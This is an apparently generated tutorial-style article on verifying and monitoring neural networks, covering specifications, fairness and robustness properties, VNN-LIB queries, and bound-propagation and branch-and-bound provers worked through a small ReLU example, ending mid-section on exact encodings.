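# Static verification and run-time monitoring of learned functions

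## The function, the specification and the two kinds of check

A learned function is fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. Neural networks and decision trees are the usual examples, and they may be used to grant or refuse loans, pick job applicants for interview, or steer a robot. Developers who deploy such a function often want more than a good average score. They may want to know that the robot never exceeds a certain speed, or that two loan applicants who differ only in gender always get the same answer. A specification is a precise statement of such a requirement, covering what the outputs must satisfy and for which inputs.

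There are two main ways to check a function against a specification. Static verification happens before deployment. A program called a prover analyses the function and tries to prove or refute that the specification holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that may never occur. Run-time monitoring happens after deployment. A program called a monitor watches the running function's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when it detects or infers a violation, so it covers only the inputs that occur.

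### A rule for every input

For ordinary code, correctness can mean that the program computes a known mathematical function, such as the factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls this functional correctness and considers it an unrealistic goal for deep learning. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if somebody could, there would probably be no need for the network. People can still write down partial requirements, for example that slightly altering an image should not change its classification.

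Such requirements mostly fit one form:

for all x in X, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

Here X is the set of inputs under consideration, P is the precondition, which narrows that set, and Q is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy. Albarghouthi writes the same specification as {P} r ← f(x) {Q}, where r is the output. In one of the book's examples, a network steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible action and taking the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft is fast, and the postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. The specification places no requirement on the output where the precondition is false, so the network could behave terribly there without violating it.

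A function small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. It is one of the most common components of neural networks, and f is a tiny network with two hidden units. Its weights were chosen by hand rather than learned, which makes no difference to a prover. Let X be the unit square, so x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let the rule be f ≤ 1.9, with no further precondition.

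The rule is false on 5.125% of the square. When x1 is at least x2, both terms contribute and f equals 2·x1, so the rule fails wherever x1 is above 0.95, an area of (1 − 0.95²)/2 = 0.04875. When x1 is less than x2, the second term is zero and f equals x1 + x2, which exceeds 1.9 only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), of area 0.0025.

### What a prover, a monitor and a test can report

A prover can return three verdicts. "Proved" means that the specification holds for every input in X. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input on which the specification fails, which the prover finds by reasoning about the function's equations or by searching. The point (1, 0) is a counterexample to f ≤ 1.9, since f(1, 0) = 2, and anyone can confirm this by running the function once. If the developer loosens the rule to f ≤ 2, the correct verdict becomes "proved", because neither 2·x1 nor x1 + x2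 can exceed 2 on the square. "Unknown" means that the prover ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to decide, so it is no evidence that the specification holds.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that breaks the rule. This seems right, since a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof.

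"Unknown" is a common verdict. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general-purpose software verifiers had 900 seconds for each of 912 benchmark programs. Most of their verdicts were inconclusive, and another 3% were wrong. The inconclusive verdicts are partly due to limited computing time. Bollig proves that for ReLU networks and specifications built from linear inequalities, an algorithm exists that always ends with a yes or a no, but it may take longer than a developer can wait. The wrong verdicts are a separate problem, because a "proved" verdict is reliable only if the prover is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved.

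A monitor returns one of two verdicts, "alarm" or "no alarm so far". It cannot return "proved", because the next input may violate the specification. It is sound if "no alarm so far" implies that no input so far has violated the specification (or, for a statistical monitor, that the specification holds with a stated probability). In the running example, the monitor only has to compute f(x) for each input that arrives and compare the result with 1.9.

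The monitor may raise no alarm on 50 inputs even though the rule fails elsewhere in the square. If the inputs are independent and uniform over the square, each one obeys the rule with probability 0.94875, so all 50 do with probability 0.94875^50, about 7%. Getting this probability below 1% takes 88 inputs. Rarer violations are much easier to miss. The rule f ≤ 1.99 fails on about 0.5% of the square, and 50 uniform inputs contain no violation of it 78% of the time.

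All of this assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed. If every input has x1 ≤ 0.5, then f stays at or below 1.5 and the monitor never raises an alarm, even after a million inputs. The monitor is working correctly, because f obeys the rule on every input checked, but the absence of alarms doesn't show that f obeys the rule on the whole square. When an input such as (0.98, 0.3) does arrive, the monitor raises an alarm only as the violation occurs.

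A monitor needs less computation than a static check. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), a paper on monitoring robot software, compares monitoring with model checking, a static method that examines every possible run of a system. Deciding whether one recorded run is permitted takes time polynomial in the length of the run. Deciding this for all runs is typically PSPACE-complete, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. A monitor also works on the actual running system. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report on run-time verification from a European research network, describes the trade-off as limited coverage in exchange for very precise information about the observed run.

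Most developers turn first to a third check, a test on held-out data, meaning examples that they kept out of training. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training data, from which the function learns its task, from validation data, which developers use to tune the learning algorithm's settings, and test data, which they use to check the resulting model. The test produces a score, such as 94% correct, whereas a proof covers every input in a declared set. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes such a proof as "a certificate rather than a test-set score". A test also differs from a monitor, because somebody picks the test inputs in advance, while a monitor checks whatever inputs arrive; *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) gives "passive testing" as another name for monitoring. Whether 50 uniformly drawn inputs come from a test or from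 deployment, they have the same 7% chance of revealing no violation of f ≤ 1.9. The test's advantage is that its examples normally come with the right answers, so it can also measure accuracy, which the rule f ≤ 1.9 does not cover.

### One input, two inputs, a population

The rule f ≤ 1.9 applies to each input separately. A single violation refutes it, and a monitor can check it as each input arrives. Many other properties that people want from a learned function depend on more than one input.

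A pair property compares the function's outputs on two inputs. (The literature uses the broader term hyperproperty.) Bollig states a fairness rule for loans in this form: any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, must receive the same decision. The running example violates the rule that swapping the two coordinates leaves the output unchanged, because f(0.8, 0.2) = 1.6 while f(0.2, 0.8) = 1. Both outputs are below 1.9, and neither reveals the violation on its own, so a monitor needs memory. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, describe a monitor that stores all past decisions and compares each new one with them. Even this monitor can detect a violation only if it receives both inputs in the pair.

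Robustness can be a single-input property or a two-input property, depending on whether one of the inputs is fixed. Suppose the rule is that every image within a small distance of a fixed image c gets the same label as c. The label of c is then a constant, so only one input varies and the rule is a single-input property. It is also a local specification, because it covers a small region around a chosen data point. A global specification covers the whole input space, and global robustness compares two varying inputs.

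Other properties concern rates. Group fairness limits how far decision rates may differ between groups of people. In one of Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's examples, the developer requires a hiring procedure to select minority applicants at more than 0.8 times the rate for everyone else. No single decision can break this rule, since one rejection is compatible with any rate. A monitor has to count decisions and infer the rate statistically, so it may raise a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the specification is true.

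A rate also depends on the distribution of inputs. For example, the rule that at most 5% of inputs give f > 1.9 is false for uniform inputs, where the rate is 5.125%, but true if x1 never exceeds 0.5, because the rate is then zero. To prove anything about a rate, a prover therefore needs a population model, a probability distribution that represents the people or inputs the function will be applied to.

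People can easily mistake a proof of one of these properties for a proof of another. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) discusses a small decision tree that hires people based on their college's rank and their years of experience. Ethnicity is not an input to the tree, so the tree trivially satisfies the pair property that changing only an applicant's ethnicity does not change the decision. But in the accompanying population model, minority applicants come from colleges ranked five places lower on average, so the tree hires them at a lower rate.

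A property can also combine these kinds. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. In its strict form it is a property of pairs, and one mismatched pair refutes it. Albarghouthi and colleagues instead require the probability that two similar people get different decisions to stay below some small ε. This version is a rate over pairs, so it tolerates a few mismatches, and it too depends on the population.

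### Origins

The idea of attaching checkable statements to a program goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in a 1949 talk that programmers make "definite assertions" from which the correctness of the whole program would follow, and tried it on a factorial routine. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea from Turing through Robert Floyd's annotated flowcharts of 1967 to Tony Hoare's 1969 notation of precondition, program and postcondition, which the {P} r ← f(x) {Q} above imitates. Hoare meant assertions for proofs. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls that when he joined Microsoft after retiring from university in 1999, he was surprised to find programmers evaluating assertions during overnight test runs to catch errors. He writes that his "basic mistake" had been to set up proof in opposition to testing. Run-time verification got its name from a workshop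 in 2001, around the time that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were checking single executions of Java programs against formal rules. In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed treating fairness as a property of programs, with the population model as precondition and the fairness bound as postcondition, so that a prover could prove or refute it. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky used a run-time monitor to check such rules in 2019, and there are now dedicated tools, such as the one that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present in *FairMon* for areas like lending, hiring and criminal justice.

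### Training data and the inputs that arrive

Both fairness proposals arose from a distrust of datasets. Training data are the records used to fit the function. Deployment inputs are those it receives afterwards, and they need not resemble the training data. Held-out test data help little, because they usually come from the same records as the training data, and Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky imagine a developer who has carefully equalised a hiring classifier's selection rates on the available data but cannot rely on the rates staying equal in use, because the data may be old or carry historical bias.

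Data are biased when their groups, labels or situations differ systematically from those that will occur in use or that the function should reflect.

A learned function can be wrong about a group with few training examples with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a lender's records hold 20,000 applicants from one group and 40 from another. The training procedure has very little data on the smaller group, and a function that is wrong about all 40 loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy.

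The labels, which are the answers attached to the training records, can be wrong or prejudiced. If managers used to turn down qualified applicants from some group, the records label those people unsuitable. A function that reproduces the labels perfectly also reproduces the prejudice, and it will get a perfect score on a held-out test from the same records.

Static verification can find violations in situations that were never recorded. Suppose that all the records for the running example have x1 ≤ 0.5. A test set drawn from them, however large, contains no violation of f ≤ 1.9. A prover that works on the full square can still return the violation at (1, 0), because it takes its inputs from the specification, not the records. This is the best protection static verification offers against incomplete data, but it depends on the developer's choice of X. If the developer copies the limits of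 X from the same records, the prover will correctly report "proved" for x1 ≤ 0.5, and the other half of the square will remain a coverage gap, a set of inputs that the check does not cover.

Prejudiced labels are harder for a prover to handle, because the errors they cause are inside X. Hoare warned that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification, and a specification that omits the prejudice is, for this purpose, in error. The proof that f ≤ 2 would still hold if every label used to train f were wrong.

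## Writing a specification that a tool can check

A developer writing a specification must decide which inputs it covers, what it requires of the output, and what format to write it in for the prover. Gaps in the data cause the most harm when the developer chooses the inputs, because a proof applies only to the inputs stated in the specification.

### Regions around data points

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns local robustness. For a data point c and a distance ε, the rule is

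for all x in X: if ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε then class(f(x)) = class(f(c)).

The expression ‖x − c‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so bounding it by ε allows every pixel of an image to change by up to ε at once. A classifier typically computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The postcondition then has one inequality for each other class, requiring c's class to score higher.

The running example becomes a classifier if we label outputs above 1 "high" and all others "low". The point (0.3, 0.2) is low because f is 0.6 there. The specification around this point holds for ε = 0.2, because x1 is then at most 0.5 and f is at most 1. It fails for ε = 0.21, because f(0.51, 0.2) = 1.02.

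A developer usually repeats the same rule for many data points. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the specification would ideally cover exactly the inputs the network will meet in operation, but that in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Developers therefore approximate it with small regions around the training data.

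This approximation omits any inputs that are not close to a record. For the lender with 20,000 records from one group and 40 from another, the specification has 20,000 regions for the first group and 40 for the second. If the prover proves all 20,000 and refutes all 40, the developer can still report that 99.8% of the regions are proved. A group with no records has no regions, so there is nothing to prove or refute for that group. If the records for the running example stop at x1 = 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the regions stop at x1 = 0.55, far from any violation of f ≤ 1.9.

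A specification made of regions around recorded examples covers few new inputs, even for groups with many examples. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and examine it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One test image of a 1 is at distance 0.53 from the nearest training image. An adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies as an 8, is only 0.2 from that same training image. Any provable region around the training image must therefore be smaller than 0.2, so it cannot reach the test image. The largest region radius (ε) in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit are further apart than that, so regions of that size around the training images covered none of the test images.

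### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues proposed describing the input set by what happens inside the network. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. For each digit, they ran the training images through the network and noted which neurons were active on at least 99% of them and which on at most 1%. These neurons and their states form the digit's activation pattern, and the remaining neurons may be in either state. The specification for digit i is:

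for all x in X: if x follows the pattern for i then class(f(x)) = i.

The prover Marabou proved this for the digit 1 over the whole input space, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. In the test set, 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 follow the pattern, or 84%. That figure is for the digit 1 alone, although the paper's abstract gives it for MNIST as a whole. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their pattern.

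Patterns that cover more images are harder to prove anything about. When the researchers kept only the neurons that had the same state on every training image of the digit 1, the resulting pattern covered 1,124 of the test images. However, it also covered 8 images of other digits, and Marabou found counterexamples even within 0.2 of a reference image.

The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were weaker. The researchers took seven images with known adversarial examples and considered only nearby inputs that also follow an activation pattern. For three of the seven, Marabou proved that the network never assigns such an input to one particular other class at ε = 0.12, ten times the usual bound. These patterns are very narrow because they include every neuron with the same state on at least 90% of the training images. On MNIST, at most 14% of a digit's test images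 follow a pattern built with that threshold.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, later widened the patterns by removing neurons one at a time, keeping each removal if Marabou could still prove the specification. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, the patterns shrank from over 700 neurons to about 500, and between 97% and 99% of the test images followed them. This took more than 700 calls to Marabou per digit. A randomised version needed only about 30 calls, but coverage of the images was roughly five percentage points lower. Large networks are still an obstacle. For the image classifier VGG-19, whose fully connected layers have 8,192 neurons, the researchers could estimate patterns but not prove anything about them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts similar rules automatically, for use in both proofs and run-time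 monitors.

Activation patterns apply to unseen images, but they still depend on the data. The patterns come from training images and the coverage figures from test images in the same collection, so 98% coverage is not evidence that the patterns cover a handwriting style missing from both. The precondition also depends on the network itself, so the proof shows only that every input with this activation pattern gets the label 1, whether or not a person would read it as a 1.

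### The whole input space

A global specification needs no data points. Well-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the source of the 55,947-feet rule. Its networks take five measurements, covering the distance to an intruder, angles and speeds, and give one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Cordeiro and colleagues describe a rule that the system's engineers wrote for an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching:

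for all s in S: if ahead(s) and approaching(s) then advice(f(s)) ≠ "clear of conflict".

Here S is the whole state space, meaning every combination of distance, angles and speeds within the system's limits. The two conditions are intervals on these measurements. The rule applies to a head-on encounter even if the training data contain no such encounters.

Such rules work when the inputs have a meaning that an expert can reason about, which single pixels do not. Pair properties can be global even for images, because they only compare outputs with each other. For a function with a numerical output, global robustness is the pair property

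for all x, y in X: if ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives adaptive cruise control as an example, since similar traffic situations should not lead to very different control actions. In the running example, the property holds for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, but it fails for any smaller δ because f(0.5, 0.2) = 1 and f(0.6, 0.2) = 1.2.

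The obvious version of global robustness for a classifier, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, is far too strong. In the running example, (0.5, 0.2) is low and (0.501, 0.2) is high, and every classifier that uses more than one class has such pairs along its decision boundary. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that the requirement forces the network to give the same output everywhere.

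One remedy, from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), is to exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Classifiers often convert their scores into numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence conf(x) is the largest of these. The requirement becomes:

for all x, y in X: if ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ then class(f(x)) = class(f(y)).

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider even this too strict. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. If the system rejects every answer below 80%, the second label does no harm. They therefore add the condition conf(y) > τ, so that only two confident, conflicting answers count as a violation. They give the example of a one-input classifier that switches class at x = 0 and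 has a confidence above 75% only when |x| is above about 1.1. With ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, it violates the specification without the added condition, because 1.1 and −0.4 get different classes, but satisfies it with the condition, because confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.2 apart.

The exemption can create its own coverage gap. If the network has low confidence for nearly everyone in a group with few training examples, the specification requires almost nothing for that group. A network that gives wrong answers with high confidence for the whole group can also satisfy the specification, because it compares outputs only with each other, not with the correct answers.

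Global specifications are also hard to prove. Athavale and colleagues report that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while the previous best method for confidence-based global robustness reached 15 ReLU neurons. Their tool handles networks with up to 500. Fukuda and colleagues tested a method for numerical outputs on 817 problems and solved more than earlier methods did. Their method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true property.

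### The query that a prover reads

Most provers for neural networks take the network as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the specification as a file in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the rule being checked. To check f ≤ 1.9 on the unit square, the developer asks whether some input has both coordinates between 0 and 1 and an output above 1.9. "Satisfiable" means that such an input exists, so the rule is false, and "unsatisfiable" means that the rule is proved.

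The developer has to negate the rule by hand, and it is easy to make mistakes. Local robustness requires the right class to score higher than every other class, so a violation is an input on which at least one other class scores as high or higher. The "and" in the rule therefore becomes an "or" in the query. A developer who forgets this asks for an input on which all the other classes score as high or higher. Such an input may not exist even if the network is not robust. The prover will then return "unsatisfiable", which is correct for that query but does not show that the network is robust.

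Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express a pair property. Boetius and Leue work around this by building a larger network that generates two nearby inputs, runs a copy of the original network on each, and computes δ minus the difference between the outputs. The pair property holds if the larger network's output is never negative, which is a single-input property. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to merging networks in this way because the prover cannot reuse what it derives about one copy when analysing the other. The merged network also differs from the one the developer deploys.

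Benchmark designers had to make similar changes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from the annual competition whose allowed output depended on the input. The format could not relate the two, so the designers added a connection that copies the input into the output. Version 1.0 of the format also lacked a formal grammar, so different provers accepted incompatible variants, and it could not specify the type of number the network uses.

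Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and provers and benchmarks adopted it during 2026. It has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each query means. Queries can refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and hidden layers, which also makes it possible to write activation patterns directly. The query below, which would follow a line giving the version number, asks whether swapping the coordinates can change the output of the running example:

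```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== U[0] X[1]) (== U[1] X[0])))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line makes g a second copy of f. The first two assertions keep X inside the unit square, and the third swaps its coordinates to produce U. The last requires Y to be greater than V, which is enough to cover any difference in outputs because X and U can trade places. The query is satisfiable, for example by X = (0.8, 0.2). The type `real` lets the prover calculate with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so a proof can fail to hold for it.

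In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification, and four benchmarks in the second track existed only in that version. One of those four concerns monotonicity, a pair property. The tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained constructs they did not support. Developers can look up what a prover supports in VNN-LIB's solver database, which collects the provers' output from a standard `supports` command.

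A query can only test whether some combination of inputs satisfies all the assertions, so it cannot express a rule such as "for every refused applicant there is a small change that would lead to acceptance". It also cannot express a limit on decision rates, because it cannot include a population model. Its arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. One benchmark about power grids needs sines and cosines, so the network itself computes them.

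### From the intended meaning to the query

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that faster provers alone will not solve these problems, because verification is partly a matter of programming-language design. They complain that specifications are too long. For example, a robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0. A more serious problem is what they call the embedding gap. Developers think in terms of applicants, speeds and yes-or-no answers, but the network receives a list of numbers, and the query has to be about those numbers.

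A program may convert a "no" or "yes" input to 0 or 1. The developer can specify that the value must be either 0 or 1, but each such choice makes the proof require much more computation. Developers usually allow every value between 0 and 1 instead. A proof over the whole interval still covers both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to any possible applicant.

A mistake that makes a specification too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it too strong. For example, a lender's program might rescale ages from 18 to 100 onto the interval from 0 to 1. A rule for applicants aged 65 and over should then start at 0.573. If the developer writes 0.65 instead, the rule starts at about age 71, and the prover can return "proved" even though the function treats 68-year-olds in the way the rule was meant to forbid.

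A formula can misstate the intended property even without any conversion. Boetius and Leue describe monotonicity as the requirement that a chosen output may not increase when a chosen input increases. Their formula compares all pairs in which the chosen input is at least as large in the second as in the first, but it doesn't require the other inputs to stay the same. In the running example, f never falls when x1 rises and x2 is fixed. If the formula let x2 change too, a prover would refute it even though the developer meant x2 to stay fixed, because x1 rises from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.1) while f falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

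Cordeiro and colleagues want developers to write the specification once, in the terms of the original problem, and have a compiler translate it. They divide the proof into three steps. The first shows that the network satisfies its low-level property, the second that the network then behaves as intended once the program has converted its inputs and outputs, and the third that the whole program meets its requirement. An ordinary neural-network prover handles only the first step.

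Two existing languages provide part of this. CAISAR can send one specification to many provers and link it to a dataset. Vehicle works with fewer provers but includes the conversion between real-world quantities and network inputs in the specification. *Vehicle* (2024) demonstrates this with a proof about a complete car controller, an example it calls a toy scenario. A compiler of this kind could prevent the age mistake if the developer describes the rescaling correctly, but it could not add a group that the developer forgot.

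### Finding what the specification leaves out

Developers can look for forgotten groups with a simple procedure:

1. List the groups of people and the operating conditions that the function may meet. Take them from eligibility rules, sensor ranges and people who know the application, because a list drawn from the training records will have the same gaps as the records.
2. Convert an example from each row into the numbers that the function receives, and check which clauses of the specification have a true precondition for it. For local clauses, count the regions in that row.
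3. Mark every row that no clause mentions. Then add a clause for it, or record it as a coverage gap.

Suppose the lender's specification contains local robustness around every training record and a pair property that changing only an applicant's gender leaves the decision unchanged. The pair property covers credit histories of 0 to 50 years, and the program enters −1 for applicants who have no credit history. The list might look like this:

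| Group or condition | Local regions | Pair property applies | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 20,000 | yes | no |
| Smaller group | 40 | yes | no |
| Interest rates above any in the records | 0 | yes | no |
| No credit history | 0 | no | yes |

The check in step 2 finds the last row, because −1 lies outside the range from 0 to 50. The developer can extend the range to include −1 and run the prover again. The two rows above it also need attention, even though a clause mentions them. For example, when interest rates are high, the specification requires only that men and women get the same decision, so a function that refuses everybody would pass.

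## Proving a property for every input

A prover has to decide a query about infinitely many inputs, so it calculates with sets of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. For ReLU networks, most provers combine two techniques. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. Branch and bound divides the problem into smaller cases wherever those ranges are too wide to settle it. In the running example, the rule f ≤ 2.2 is true because f never exceeds 2 on the unit square, but proving it requires both techniques.

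### Interval bounds

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and then applies ReLU to it. In the running example, the pre-activations are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

Interval bound propagation keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, the prover takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases, so the prover can simply apply it to both ends of the interval:

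- z1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(z1) lies in [0, 2].
- z2 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(z2) lies in [0, 1].
- f therefore lies in [0, 3].

The upper bound of 3 is above 2.2, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. It is too high because z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), while z2 reaches 1 only at (1, 0). The intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x2.

Urban's 2024 lecture *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* gives an example of a network with two hidden layers and two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The network picks the class with the higher score. Interval analysis bounds the first class's score between 0 and 10 and the second's between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the prover cannot determine which class scores higher. If the prover instead writes every neuron as a formula in the two inputs, many terms cancel. The second score simplifies to the sum of the inputs minus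 1, which lies between −1 and 1, and the first lies between 2 and 8, so the network always picks the first class.

### Linear bounds

The formulas in Urban's example stay exact because every hidden neuron is active for all the inputs considered. A neuron is active on a set of inputs if the lower bound of its pre-activation is at least zero, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and inactive if the upper bound is at most zero. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the neuron is unstable. In the running example, the first neuron is active on the whole square, so ReLU(z1) is exactly x1 + x2, while the second neuron is unstable.

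For an unstable neuron, the prover encloses the bend in ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph. The lower line is valid for every slope α in the range, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the slope as a parameter to optimise. Ladner and colleagues report that the prover α,β-CROWN optimises it by gradient ascent.

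With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for the second neuron is (z2 + 1)/2. This gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2.5, which is better than 3 but still above 2.2. At (1, 1) the second neuron's pre-activation is 0, so its true output is 0, but the line gives 0.5. This error accounts for the whole difference between 2.5 and f(1, 1) = 2.

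In a deeper network, the prover starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its lines, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. This method, which Urban's lecture calls back-substitution, lets terms cancel before the prover computes any numbers.

Intervals and linear bounds are both over-approximations, meaning that the range they produce contains every value f can take and usually some it cannot. If the whole range satisfies the rule, every actual output does too, so an over-approximation cannot by itself lead to a false proof, although faulty code and rounding errors can. If part of the range breaks the rule, that part may contain no actual outputs. For example, the range from linear bounds includes 2.5, which f never reaches. A prover that stops at linear bounds can prove f ≤ 2.5 but must return "unknown" for f ≤ 2.2, although both rules are true.

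### Branch and bound

To settle such cases, the prover splits the problem:

1. It puts the whole input set on a list of open cases.
2. It takes a case from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the rule, it closes the case.
3. If they don't, it runs the network on a suspicious input from the case, such as the one where the upper bound is highest. If the output breaks the rule, the prover stops and returns this input as a counterexample.
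4. Otherwise it splits the case in two. Usually it picks an unstable neuron, assumes that it is active in one half and inactive in the other, and puts both halves on the list.
5. When the list is empty, the prover returns "proved".

For f ≤ 2.2, the suspicious input is (1, 1), where f = 2, so the rule holds there. Only the second neuron is unstable, so the prover splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 ≥ x2, the neuron is active and f = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If x1 ≤ x2, the neuron is inactive and f = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. The two cases cover the square, so the rule holds for every input.

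The property f ≤ 1.9 fails in the case x1 ≥ x2, because f equals 2·x1 there and reaches 2 when x1 = 1. The prover runs the function on one such point, (1, 0), and returns it as a counterexample. A prover that checks the suspicious input (1, 1) before splitting into cases stops earlier, because f(1, 1) is also 2.

| Method | Upper bound on f | f ≤ 2.2 | f ≤ 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | unknown | unknown |
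| Linear bounds | 2.5 | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound | 2 | proved | refuted by (1, 0) |

The prover can also split the ranges of the inputs. Suppose it cuts the square into strips of width h along x2. On a strip where x2 runs from a to a + h, intervals give the upper bound (1 + a + h) + (1 − a) = 2 + h. Five strips of width 0.2 therefore prove f ≤ 2.2 without linear bounds. Splitting the neuron proved f ≤ 2 with two cases, but no number of strips can prove it this way, because 2 + h is always above 2. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them, such as the five measurements in ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces more than a million boxes. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, PyRAT, that splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

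Splitting a neuron also gives the prover a new fact, such as x1 ≥ x2, that simple bound propagation cannot use because it treats each neuron separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises β-CROWN, a method that attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each such fact. For example, the upper bound of x2 − x1 over the whole square is 1. In the half where x1 ≥ x2, the prover can add β(x1 − x2) and still get a valid upper bound, because this term is never negative there. With β = 1 the sum is 0, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.

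A network with N unstable neurons has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons, which for 50 neurons is about 10^15. The prover is only fast if it can close most cases early, and this depends on which neuron it splits first. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) illustrates this with the function −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The prover must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If it splits the first neuron first, then in the inactive case x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 cannot be positive. The second neuron is then inactive too, the output is 0, and the prover can close the case without another split. If it splits the second neuron first, the case where that neuron is inactive leaves the first neuron undecided and may need another split.

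Swisa and Katz tested rules for choosing which neuron to split on, using 170 queries about ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit for each. The prover Marabou ran out of time on 63 queries with one common rule and on 23 with a learned rule, which took about two hours to train. Using a learned function here is safe because both halves of a split still get checked, so a bad split only wastes time.

### Exact encodings

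An exact encoding describes the network to a general-purpose solver without over-approximation. One kind uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The prover introduces one variable for each neuron's pre-activation and another for its output. It writes the weighted sums as linear equations and the violation of the property as a linear inequality, and sets the ReLU relations aside. A linear-programming solver then looks for values that satisfy these linear constraints.

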